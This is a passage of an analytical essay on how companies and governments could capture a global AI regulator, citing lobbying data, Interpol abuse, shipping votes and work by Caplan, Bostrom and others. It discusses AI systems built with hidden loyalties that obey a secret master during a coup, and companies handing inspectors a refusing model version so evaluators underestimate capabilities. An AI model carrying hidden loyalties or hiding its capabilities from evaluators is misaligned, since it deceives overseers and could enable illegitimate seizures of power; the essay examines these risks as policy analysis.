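Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. A majority worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One of those three said companies weren't trying to create barriers to competition because they hadn't yet made AI a commercial success, which is no longer a good reason.

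Wei and colleagues didn't contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the companies had no chance to give their side. The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, which could differ from how much it changed policy. Showing people a list may have reminded them of channels they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned.

### Depending on the company for knowledge

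Suppose a global regulator wants to know whether a new model could help someone design a pathogen. It needs the company to provide the model, explain which safeguards are switched on, and allow enough time and computing power for tests. The company could provide these only a week before the launch, or give inspectors a version that refuses dangerous questions and let them conclude that the model can't answer them. If the inspectors published a harsh report, the company could be slower to help next time. A legal right of access would reduce this problem, but the inspectors would still need the company's engineers to explain the system.

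The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, is the closest thing to a working example. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, cite reporting that, for security and intellectual property reasons, the institute often doesn't publish its results or reveal whether companies acted on them. They also write that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have supported it financially. The secrecy has a good justification, since publishing a detailed account of how to get a model to help with a weapon would be dangerous. But the secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the institute is being discreet or has become too close to the companies.

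Private evaluators could have worse incentives. Yew and Judge compare them to credit rating agencies, which had a strong incentive to give banks' bonds good ratings because the banks were paying them. An evaluator that depends on repeat business from AI companies has a similar incentive.

However, companies don't always use their superior knowledge to overwhelm regulators with evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably don't capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. But they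 also cite earlier work by Yackee and colleagues, which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules in general. If both findings hold for AI, that influence must come from something other than the evidence in their comments, and private meetings are an obvious candidate.

### Jobs and money

A regulator needs staff who understand the most capable AI systems, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies it would regulate. An inspector who hopes to join one of these companies later may avoid antagonizing it, and one who has just left a company may still share the views of former colleagues.

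Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues gave examples of government officials who moved into the AI industry. Cédric O, a former senior French official who had been critical of technology companies, co-founded the French AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the leader of the US Senate, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The experts disagreed about how serious the problem was, though several expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

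Movement of staff between regulators and industry isn't always harmful. In some of the theories Dal Bó reviews, an official who wants a job in industry may work harder to understand it, or may be strict to look competent. And an AI inspectorate that refused to hire from the companies would have trouble finding people able to do the work.

Companies also spend far more on lobbying than their critics do. Industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, and their total number had risen by 120% in a year. Also in 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry.

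By 2026, some of the money was going into elections. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports on Leading the Future, a political fund that supports policies friendly to the AI industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was its biggest donor, and the company's head of global affairs helped drive the effort. The fund campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety and transparency. New York's governor signed the Act anyway, so a well-funded campaign doesn't always succeed.

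AI companies could influence an unelected global regulator by lobbying its member governments, most of which would be elected. They might need to win over only one. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, for example, an American company that persuaded the US government to block inspections of American data centres wouldn't need to influence the regulator's own staff.

### Setting the agenda

Companies can influence regulators without bribes or threats by framing the debate. According to Wei and colleagues' interviewees, companies tell politicians that regulation would mean losing the race with China or that safety and innovation conflict. They also draw attention to other people's responsibilities. For example, a developer might say that customers are responsible for harmful uses of its model, and so avoid rules on how it trains the model.

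AI companies' own safety policies can become the starting point for the law. If every company already promises to test its models for certain dangers, officials may write those tests into the rules, whether or not they are the right ones. One expert thought large companies might want this, because they would have little more to do while their competitors would have to catch up.

Some companies also prefer to argue about technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage. One interviewee compared this to debating military strategy with an army that has all the statistics. But the details do matter, because a regulator has to decide whether to limit a training run to 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ operations, and citizens without technical training can't contribute much to that decision.

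*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper from the Irish research group AI Accountability Lab, looked for 27 patterns of corporate capture in 100 news articles published around the negotiation of the EU AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. It found 249 cases, and control of the narrative was among the most common kinds. The paper is a useful catalogue of tactics, but it gives little idea of how often they work, because a news article can show a company promoting a story about AI without showing that any rule changed.

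Sometimes regulators and companies think alike. Officials may admire successful founders, go to the same events, and assume that people who build AI understand its dangers best. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large percentage had. They were still critics, so such ties don't determine what people think. But this kind of capture would be hard to spot at a global regulator, because an inspector who had absorbed the industry's outlook would honestly deny favouring the industry.

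### Using safety work to argue against laws

Yew and Judge argue that AI companies use safety research to steer governments towards voluntary standards. They say companies present tests of dangerous capabilities as rigorous enough to support their own promises but too new to support a law. In his 2024 response to SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of these tests was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that the science was "nascent" and that officials should help to develop it. More research then makes the voluntary system look more respectable while legislation is delayed.

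Their argument also covers open-source models and alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act because of its importance to innovation, and the final law contains a partial exemption. Companies increasingly use AI to supervise other AI systems as part of alignment work. Yew and Judge worry that this makes it harder to say which person or company is responsible when alignment fails.

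They don't claim that the techniques are useless or that everyone promoting them is insincere. The tests are immature, but that weakness can also support strict limits like Miotti's, so it can't by itself justify waiting to legislate. A company that cites it as a reason to wait also has to explain why the same uncertainty doesn't apply equally to its decision to build the model.

By Carpenter's standard, Yew and Judge show that companies tried to influence the law, but mostly don't show that the law changed as a result. The open-source exemption comes closest to showing that it did. At least one company has also changed its position, since Amodei now wants a law that would limit the speed of AI development.

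### When companies ask for international rules

At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings describes the companies' proposal as "obviously self-serving". The companies want to avoid different rules in each country, as well as in each American state. Amodei urged the G7 leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter".

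That motive isn't sinister, and common rules might well be better for safety too. The danger is that the companies get common technical standards while governments only appear to regulate them. Brookings thinks the companies would prefer this. It discloses that Google and Meta give it unrestricted donations. Wei and colleagues' interviewees worry about this kind of tie, but Brookings's criticism of the companies suggests that the donations haven't had much influence here.

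OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, had a similarly mixed reception. Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a UN office, told Goldman that OpenAI was "the most interested party" and would operate under constraints it had largely helped to define. She still thought the paper deserved serious attention, because governments were behind. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called it "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", because its ideas would require huge political changes and were unlikely to happen by themselves.

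Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, liked the proposals on auditing and incident reporting. But he hoped OpenAI would stop attacking politicians who supported the policies it now endorsed, and mentioned the campaign against Bores. He also accuses OpenAI of trying to intimidate supporters of a California transparency law, though he isn't a neutral witness, since he says Encode was one of the groups targeted.

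Companies have also gained seats in international bodies. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission. Its more than 40 members include heads of state, UN leaders, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the commission has no members from civil society or universities, which prompted an open letter of protest.

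The commission can't make rules, so the companies haven't captured a regulator by joining it. Its job is to expand access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides. The seats may still be valuable, because companies will help to decide which problems are urgent before anyone drafts a treaty. A future regulator might also recruit from the same group of people. The ITU's technical groups could matter more. Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments belong to a coalition that backs a new ITU group on verifying the identity of AI agents. If a global regulator later adopted such a group's standards, these companies would have helped to write its rules years earlier.

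### Barriers to entry or a slower race?

Companies may ask for regulation because they want barriers to entry. Suppose a licence for a large training run costs $50 million. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue and one such run a year would spend 0.5% of its revenue on the licence. A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue would spend half. If the licence deters a competitor that would have taken 5% of the larger company's sales, it protects $500 million of revenue, ten times its cost. The larger company could sensibly support licensing even if it thought AI was perfectly safe.

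This explanation works less well for the most advanced systems. One of Wei and colleagues' experts said that regulatory barriers don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, and a $50 million licence would add only 5% to that. The companies that can afford such runs are also the competitors OpenAI or Google most need to worry about. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers in recent decades, although large ones have often turned existing regulations to their advantage. OpenAI's 2023 proposal exempted smaller developers altogether, which suggests it wasn't meant to keep them out.

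The other explanation is that the companies sincerely want someone to restrain a race that none of them can stop alone. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, even a selfish company would support a rule that made all of them careful.

Both explanations could be true of the same proposal. In economists' story of the Baptists and the bootleggers, both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. The R Street Institute compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. A chief executive could be both Baptist and bootlegger, fearing extinction and noticing that the proposed rules would be hardest on other companies.

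A company's support for a rule is better evidence of concern about safety, rather than self-interest, when the rule would weaken its own position. A limit on the size of training runs hurts the leading company most, since its competitors can catch up to the limit, so support from the leader would be more convincing than support from a company in fourth place. Support for an equal delay for everyone, like the one Amodei proposes, is weaker evidence because the delay could slow the race and also preserve the leader's position.

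Companies' private conduct is probably more revealing than their public statements. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and that their trade associations generally lobby against it. A sincere company would ask lawmakers for the same rules in private as in public, and would leave a trade association that lobbied against those rules. It would also accept inspectors it hadn't chosen and rules on the models it uses internally. Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees is decent evidence of sincerity, since it exposes the company to criticism and does little to keep competitors out of the market.

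The campaign against Bores is a reason to doubt that OpenAI's public support for regulation is sincere. It isn't conclusive, because Brockman's donations may reflect his own views, and someone could oppose a state law while wanting a national or global one. If that is their position, OpenAI's leaders should be willing to spend as much on getting the global rules they say they want as they have spent on fighting state ones.

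Sincerity wouldn't rule out capture, though. A chief executive who believes his company is more careful than the others will want rules that keep it ahead, and may see them as a safety measure. He could then press a global regulator for special treatment with a clear conscience, and officials who shared his fear of extinction might find him unusually persuasive.

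## How could a government or ruler capture it?

A government trying to capture an international regulator has an advantage over any company because it is already a member. It can vote, nominate officials and ask for investigations, and it can pay or threaten other members. Governments have done all of this in existing organisations, mostly to win favours or pursue particular people, but in one case a dictatorship took over the whole organisation.

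### Interpol's wanted lists

Interpol passes requests between the police forces of its member countries. A red notice asks police everywhere to find someone and, where their own law allows it, to hold them while a court considers extradition. Interpol's constitution forbids activity "of a political, military, religious or racial character", as quoted in Friling Law's *How To Challenge Politically Motivated And Abusive INTERPOL Red Notices* (2026). Authoritarian governments evade this ban by accusing their opponents of ordinary crimes such as fraud.

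In March 2025, police at Nairobi airport detained Yassir Arman, a Sudanese opposition politician, because Sudan had requested a red notice. Kenyan officials recognised within a day that the request was political and released him. According to Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on paper*, two Salvadoran lawyers who had represented persecuted human rights defenders faced extradition proceedings in Spain before Interpol revoked their notices.

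It's hard to say how common such abuse is. Interpol has about 86,000 active red notices and has made fewer than 10% of them public, according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents*. Its review commission removed at least 322 as unjustified in 2024, or about 0.4% of the total. But challenged Russian requests fail far more often. Davies, in *How Russia games Interpol to target Ukrainians*, counts at least 700 challenges over a decade, of which some 400 succeeded. Davies is a barrister who defends people against these notices, but leaked internal reports support him. They show that close to half of the 194 Russia-linked files the commission reviewed in 2024 failed to meet Interpol's standards, according to Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world’s most repressive regimes*. Half is probably too high an estimate for Russian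 notices in general, because people with good cases are presumably more likely to complain. Many targets don't know they are on the list, so 0.4% is probably too low for all notices.

Interpol tried to correct the problem in 2016 by setting up a task force to check requests more carefully, but some governments moved to other channels. Keith, in *INTERPOL is at a crossroads amid rising global repression*, describes how Turkey reports its opponents' passports as lost or stolen, so that border guards stop the holders and may send them back to Turkey. JURIST, citing a BBC investigation, reports that Interpol also restricted Russia's use of the system, then quietly dropped some of the restrictions in 2025. On 30 November 2026, Interpol's members voted unanimously to make the Silver Notice, which helps police trace criminals' money and property, permanent. Leung (2026), in *Interpol adds Silver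 Notice to track criminal assets across borders*, reports that police traced or identified more than $55 million during the trial period, and that a lawyer who welcomed the notice still warned that autocratic governments might use it to hunt dissidents.

Any member of Interpol can request a notice, so these governments didn't need to control its leadership. An AI regulator would be open to the same abuse if any member could report a suspect. Under a treaty that banned some AI research, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, a dictatorship could accuse an exiled engineer of breaking the ban and ask other governments to question her or send her home.

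The Nazis took over Interpol's predecessor, the International Criminal Police Commission, after Germany annexed Austria in 1938. The commission had its headquarters in Vienna. Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the Nazi security police, became its president in 1940, and the headquarters later moved to Berlin. Most other countries stopped taking part, and the organisation started again in 1946. Its members had chosen to base it in a small republic, but that didn't protect it once a dictatorship controlled the building, the staff and the files.

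### Threats and payments

At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, private interests can act through a government's seat. Each government chooses its own delegates, and some choose people from the shipping industry. InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying, found in 2017 that business interests were directly represented in 31% of national delegations at a meeting of the IMO's environment committee. A company in Virginia runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry, one of the largest in the world, and its employees have sat in the country's delegation. An AI company could make a similar arrangement with a small country that hosted its data centres.

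In 2025 the United States put pressure on the International Maritime Organization (IMO) from outside. The IMO's environment committee had approved a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions in April, by 63 votes to 16, and was due to adopt it in October. A week before the October meeting, the US government threatened countries that supported the charge with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials. Members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

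Nobody can prove that the threats decided the vote, because Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters also opposed the charge. But some governments that had supported the charge in April changed sides, and eight votes is a small margin. Someone could fairly call this hard bargaining instead of capture, since the United States made its threats openly and the IMO's staff did nothing improper. No commission could overturn the vote on the ground that a member had threatened the others, whereas Interpol's commission can delete a bad red notice.

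Governments also offer money. Ten of the 15 seats on the UN Security Council go to temporary members, which serve for two years and have no veto. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that a developing country's American aid rises by 59% and its UN aid by 8% when it takes one of these seats.

This pattern fits vote buying much better than the innocent explanations. A seat might draw attention to a country's needs, or a country that was gaining influence anyway might win both aid and a seat. But the extra aid began in the year of the election and disappeared almost as soon as the term ended, when the country presumably had much the same needs as before. Aid also rose more in years of international crisis, which countries couldn't have predicted when they stood for election. Most of the increase in UN aid seems to have come through UNICEF, the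 UN children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009), in *Development aid and international politics*, studied 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that temporary members also got more World Bank projects, although their loans were no larger. None of this evidence shows a government accepting money for a particular vote, and some of the countries would no doubt have voted the same way without the money. Punishment is easier to see. After Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, the United States cut aid to Yemen.

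Kuziemko and Werker call for measures to protect temporary members from the great powers' money, but they remain exposed to it. It is surprising that anyone pays for these votes, because by one standard measure of voting power that Kuziemko and Werker cite, each temporary member has less than 0.2% of the power in the Council, compared with 19.6% for each permanent member.

Votes on an AI regulator's council could be worth much more. Suppose the council has 15 members, refusing a licence takes nine votes, and a government that wants a refusal is five votes short. If it normally gives five poor countries on the council $100 million each a year, raising their aid by 59% would cost $295 million a year, whereas a single large AI data centre costs billions.

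### What capture would be worth

A false Interpol red notice can ruin someone's life, but an AI regulator's decisions might change which countries are powerful. Suppose the regulator approves one country's training runs in two weeks and takes six months to approve everyone else's. The other countries would stay more than five months behind, and nobody would have openly broken a rule.

The regulator would also see secret test results. If a model is good at finding software flaws, a spy agency could learn from its test report which flaws it found and how to get past its safeguards. Even a summary would show which countries were close behind the leader. If the regulator ran the most powerful AI systems itself, as Miotti's MAGIC would, whoever captured the regulator would get those systems too.

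The possible outcomes range from unfairness to something nobody could undo.

| Outcome | What the capturing government does | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Gets faster approvals and puts its own people in senior posts | Publicity, appeals, a change of leadership |
| Selective enforcement | Has inspectors search rivals' data centres and overlook its own secret ones | Other countries' intelligence agencies, or enough members leaving |
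| One state's monopoly on advanced AI | Holds everyone else to limits that it ignores, or takes over the only legal project | A rival with enough chips and time to catch up, or a war |
| Permanent dictatorship | Uses the monopoly to disable opposition at home and abroad | Nothing |

The abuse of Interpol falls somewhere between the first two rows. The Security Council payments and the shipping vote are closer to ordinary influence, and even the Nazis gained only a police organisation and its files. These cases are good reason to expect favouritism and selective enforcement. The two worst outcomes have no precedent among international organisations, so the worry about them rests on arguments about what a much more powerful organisation would make possible.

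### Why a world dictatorship might last

The economist Bryan Caplan makes the best-known argument of this kind in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He asks why the most oppressive governments of the twentieth century didn't last. Nazi Germany lost a war, but Hitler had no serious opposition at home and might have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and were secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Caplan concludes that their systems ended because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them, not because the systems worked badly. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives, and Gorbachev lost control of his reforms.

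A totalitarian government therefore has to make sure each new leader is as ruthless as the last. Caplan thinks this was difficult mainly because freer countries existed alongside it. Senior officials could see that people there were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A government could cut off contact, as North Korea did, but then it would stop learning from other countries and fall behind. Foreigners might eventually be able to remove it at little risk to themselves.

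A totalitarian world government wouldn't have this problem. Its officials would have no better society to envy, and it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that people in a badly governed country can sometimes "vote with their feet" by moving to another, but that the subjects of a world government would have nowhere to go.

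A dictator would still die eventually, but Caplan suggests that a future regime could extend its leader's life, or use brain scans and genetic tests to keep doubters out of the ruling party. He thinks better surveillance of the public would add little, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. The main danger to the regime came from secret sceptics near the top. AI could plausibly reduce that danger by searching officials' messages for signs of doubt, or by continuing to enforce a ruler's instructions after his death.

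Caplan gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate rises to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall. These figures imply that he gives a single world state at most a 20% chance, because 25% of 20% is already 5%. He admits that the estimates involve guesswork, and nobody could check them against past cases.

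Caplan's 5% is hard to use as an argument against an AI regulator. Inspecting data centres wouldn't reduce the number of countries, so taken literally, his estimate for a world with such a regulator would be closer to 0.1%. He would probably reply that agencies grow. He imagines governments getting tired of negotiating one environmental treaty at a time and creating a global environmental agency, then using economic pressure on countries that refuse to join. Environmental rules affect most of the economy, so the agency would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. AI is also spreading through the whole economy, and an agency that started by licensing huge training runs could be asked to deal with deepfakes, unemployment and military robots, while the world nominally still had almost 200 countries.

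But international agencies don't always grow like this. The IAEA still has no authority over the major powers' arsenals, and its members can refuse to give it any.

### Coups without soldiers

Dictators have always depended on other people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, but the coup collapsed within days, partly because soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that AI could remove this dependence. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group might seize power without persuading many people to help.

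They describe three ways this could become possible. A head of state or company could openly deploy AI systems that obey them personally. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others trust, so that an army's robots would obey their secret master during a coup. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons. The targets include established democracies, where coups have been very rare.

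A ruler who seized one country would inherit its seat on the global regulator's council, its inspectors and its share of any secrets. Scher and colleagues' treaty relies on the United States and China to restrain each other, but it can't guarantee that either government will still answer to the same people in ten years. If a president used AI to overpower Congress and the courts, other countries would be sharing control of the regulator with a dictator. They might have to choose between accepting this and breaking up the treaty that prevented an AI race.

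A regulator could also make a coup harder. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want independent checks for hidden loyalties in AI systems, and rules that stop these systems from helping anyone seize power illegally. International inspectors could do some of this work, and might be more willing than a president's own appointees to report that an army's AI obeyed only the president. The risk is that the regulator would gain the power to alter AI systems as well as inspect them. If it could decide whose instructions every advanced model had to follow, whoever captured it would gain the same kind of control that a hidden loyalty provides.

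*AI-Enabled Coups* is an argument about future technology, and no one has yet carried out the kind of coup it describes. The argument seems most convincing for countries whose armies have already handed many jobs over to AI. Until an army has done that, a would-be dictator still has to worry that soldiers will refuse orders.

### The case for enforcement everywhere

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues that we may eventually need global enforcement despite these dangers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

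Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Making one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is difficult and expensive to produce, but nobody knew that in 1933. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, governments could hardly have prevented the destruction of many cities. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million might be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that would be over 8,000 people.

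His hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless we leave the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy everything. He sets the threshold for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

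If almost anyone can cause the disaster, governments need to watch almost everyone. Bostrom imagines people wearing cameras and microphones around their necks while AI checks for suspicious activity. If the danger comes from states that each gain by doing something destructive, as in an arms race, the world needs an authority that can restrain them. Where a government won't monitor its own citizens, the world would need both the surveillance and the authority.

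As long as advanced AI needs large data centres, a regulator could monitor those without surveilling individuals. It would need much more intrusive surveillance only if better algorithms let people build dangerous AI at home. That possibility is a reason to be wary of promises that the regulator's powers would stay limited.

Bostrom warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", and that if a sufficiently harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the government might never again allow anyone to try an alternative. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh this risk, and he doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. Still, he doubts that governments can wait until the danger is obvious, because negotiating and building such a system could take many years, and the warning might come days before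 the disaster.

Bostrom also argues that building a surveillance system carefully in calm times might *reduce* the risk of totalitarianism, if the alternative is that frightened governments build a worse one during a crisis. This seems right, because after a serious AI disaster, voters would probably accept almost any regulator that promised to prevent another, and few people would check who controlled it. But a system that already exists is easier to misuse in a crisis, and Bostrom accepts that keeping one on standby could make oppression more likely.

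### How close would a regulator come to a world government?

The bodies that Caplan and Bostrom worry about are far more powerful than most proposed AI regulators. The totalitarian governments Caplan describes controlled the police, the army, the media and the economy, none of which an AI inspectorate would control. Its director could write an unfair report about a data centre in India, but couldn't arrest an Indian journalist who criticised it. If the director tried to act like a world ruler, the Indian government could expel the inspectors.

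Several steps separate a global regulator from a global dictatorship, but even an inspectorate without an army may be dangerous if a government with an army captures it. Suppose one government gets its people into the senior posts, and they hold up rivals' training runs while overlooking a secret project at home. The regulator keeps the rivals behind without using force, and after two or three years the secret project produces AI that can disable other countries' weapons and communications. For this plan to work, the rivals have to stay in the agreement while evidence of cheating builds up, and the AI has to be good enough to overcome nuclear-armed states. Both seem unlikely, though the second depends on how powerful AI becomes.

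The proposals differ a great deal in how much of this work they would do for a dictator.

Trager and colleagues' certification body is the furthest from a world government, since it can enforce its rules only through trade. Altman's US-led forum is almost as far from one. If it were captured, it would most likely favour the US, which is close to being part of the proposal already, but a country that disliked the terms could buy Chinese models instead.

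The United States and China could block each other under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, so neither could easily capture it alone. But together they could use its inspections, and its permission to attack unauthorised projects, to dominate other countries. Caplan warns that a few totalitarian states might be nearly as stable as one, since none of them would make the others look bad. That would require both countries to become totalitarian first, and neither could let the other get far ahead.

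Adding remote switches for chips would bring the treaty much closer to a world government, because whoever held them could coerce a country without sending soldiers. The danger would be greatest if one office held all the switches, and smaller if several mutually hostile governments had to agree before using them.

MAGIC comes closest of the four, because its legal monopoly on the most powerful AI is almost exactly the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. If its AI became powerful enough, MAGIC could build or take over an army, so it wouldn't need to start with one. Bostrom mentions in passing a body that would come even closer, with its own nuclear arsenal to deter states from breaking the rules. He also notes that if the only goal were to prevent devastation, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose its rules on everyone in an emergency,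 though many people would call that the capture they were trying to avoid.

If a second regulator under Chinese leadership had real power, it would limit how much anyone could gain by capturing the first. But the two sides would still be racing each other.

### Who wins if nobody regulates?

An unregulated race might also end with one company or government in control, though critics of a global regulator sometimes compare it with a world in which power stays divided. If the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, the owner could become a dictator without capturing a regulator, and there would be no inspectors, council or treaty partners who might notice what it was doing.

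Suppose there's a 6% chance that a race without a regulator ends in permanent control by a small group, and that a regulator would halve that chance by slowing the leaders down. The regulator would then reduce the overall risk of dictatorship as long as it added less than three percentage points through capture. Someone who thinks the chance is only 1% should accept a regulator only if it adds less than half a point. These numbers are invented, and they may be the only thing people disagree about.

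There are decent reasons to think the lower figure is more realistic. Bauschard doubts that a slight lead in AI would turn into military domination. Caplan, writing in 2008, considered whether a country might use an AI breakthrough to subjugate the rest of the world, but thought modern communications would spread the discovery too quickly. Companies have copied one another's AI methods quickly since then. But they can't copy a data centre, and the United States has most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so it could do much more than other countries with the same knowledge.

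The advocates' reply also works much better for some regulators than for others. A limit on training that applied equally to everyone would make it harder for any company or government to get far enough ahead to rule the rest, as long as inspectors enforced it fairly. MAGIC would stop the race by creating a single winner in advance. Its supporters would have to show that the people running it would be safer rulers than whoever might otherwise have won, and would stay that way once they had the world's only superintelligence.

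## Does preventing extinction outweigh the risk of capture?

Preventing extinction outweighs the risk of capture if the regulator removes a fairly large extinction risk and people can usually undo the capture. If capture is likely to be permanent, the trade often fails, even for someone who cares only about humanity's long-term future. The argument for accepting the risk has four steps:

1. Extinction is irreversible and destroys all the value the future could have had.
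2. Capture usually leaves people alive, and they or their descendants can undo it.
3. A global regulator would lower the risk of extinction by enough to matter.
4. So the regulator is worth having, even if somebody will probably capture it.

Few people dispute the first step. Most of the disagreement is about how often "usually" is in the second step and how much "enough" is in the third. The conclusion doesn't follow until someone specifies both.

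### Where the argument comes from

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most readers to disagree. Survivors of the first war could eventually rebuild, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, while the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. People who would accept capture to avoid extinction treat capture like the first war, as a disaster humanity could recover from.

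Bostrom put numbers on this in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). If the Earth could support a billion people at a time for a billion years, about 10¹⁶ people could still live here. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. His rule of thumb for helping humanity, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

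In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates a one in ten chance that AI with the wrong goals causes an existential catastrophe within a century. He also gives reasons for preventing extinction that don't depend on counting future lives. One is that extinction would waste what past generations built and handed on.

None of the three works argues that a captured regulator would be acceptable. Arguing this would require a way to compare the harm of capture with the harm of extinction.

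### The argument as a calculation

Suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a future in which someone has captured the regulator is worth *v*. The extinction risk is *p₀* without the regulator and *p₁* with it, and the chance of capture is *q*. Without the regulator, the expected value of the future is 1 − *p₀*. With it, humanity survives with probability 1 − *p₁*, but capture then takes away an average of *q*(1 − *v*). So the regulator is better if

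(1 − *p₁*)(1 − *q*(1 − *v*)) > 1 − *p₀*.

Suppose the regulator cuts the extinction risk from 10% to 5% and has a 20% chance of being captured. If *v* is 0.9, the future is worth 0.931 with the regulator and 0.90 without it, so the regulator is worth having. If *v* is 0.5, the future is worth only 0.855 with the regulator, so the world is better off without it. The two options are equal when *v* is about 0.74. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes for now that a captured regulator would still be as good at preventing extinction.

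More simply, the regulator is better if the expected loss from capture, *q*(1 − *v*), is less than (*p₀* − *p₁*)/(1 − *p₁*), which is slightly more than the reduction in extinction risk. In the example, the expected loss has to stay below 5.3%.

For someone who cares equally about every part of the future, *v* depends almost entirely on whether capture ends. Suppose a dictator controls the regulator for 50 years before people overthrow him, and humanity then lasts a million years. Even if those 50 years were worth nothing, *v* would be 0.99995. But if an endless tyranny is worth no more than extinction, *v* is about 0.9 when one capture in ten never ends, and about 0.5 when half never end.

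Someone who cares mainly about people alive today can't dismiss 50 years of dictatorship so easily, because many of those people would spend the rest of their lives under it, even though their grandchildren would be free. If the dictatorship took away 40% of the value of their lives, *v* would be 0.6. The regulator would then be worth 0.874 in the example, less than the 0.90 without it.

### How likely is extinction?

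The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The median answer was 5% when the question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10% when it asked about the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI. The second is a special case of the first, so it should be less likely. The answers suggest that many researchers didn't have a settled estimate.

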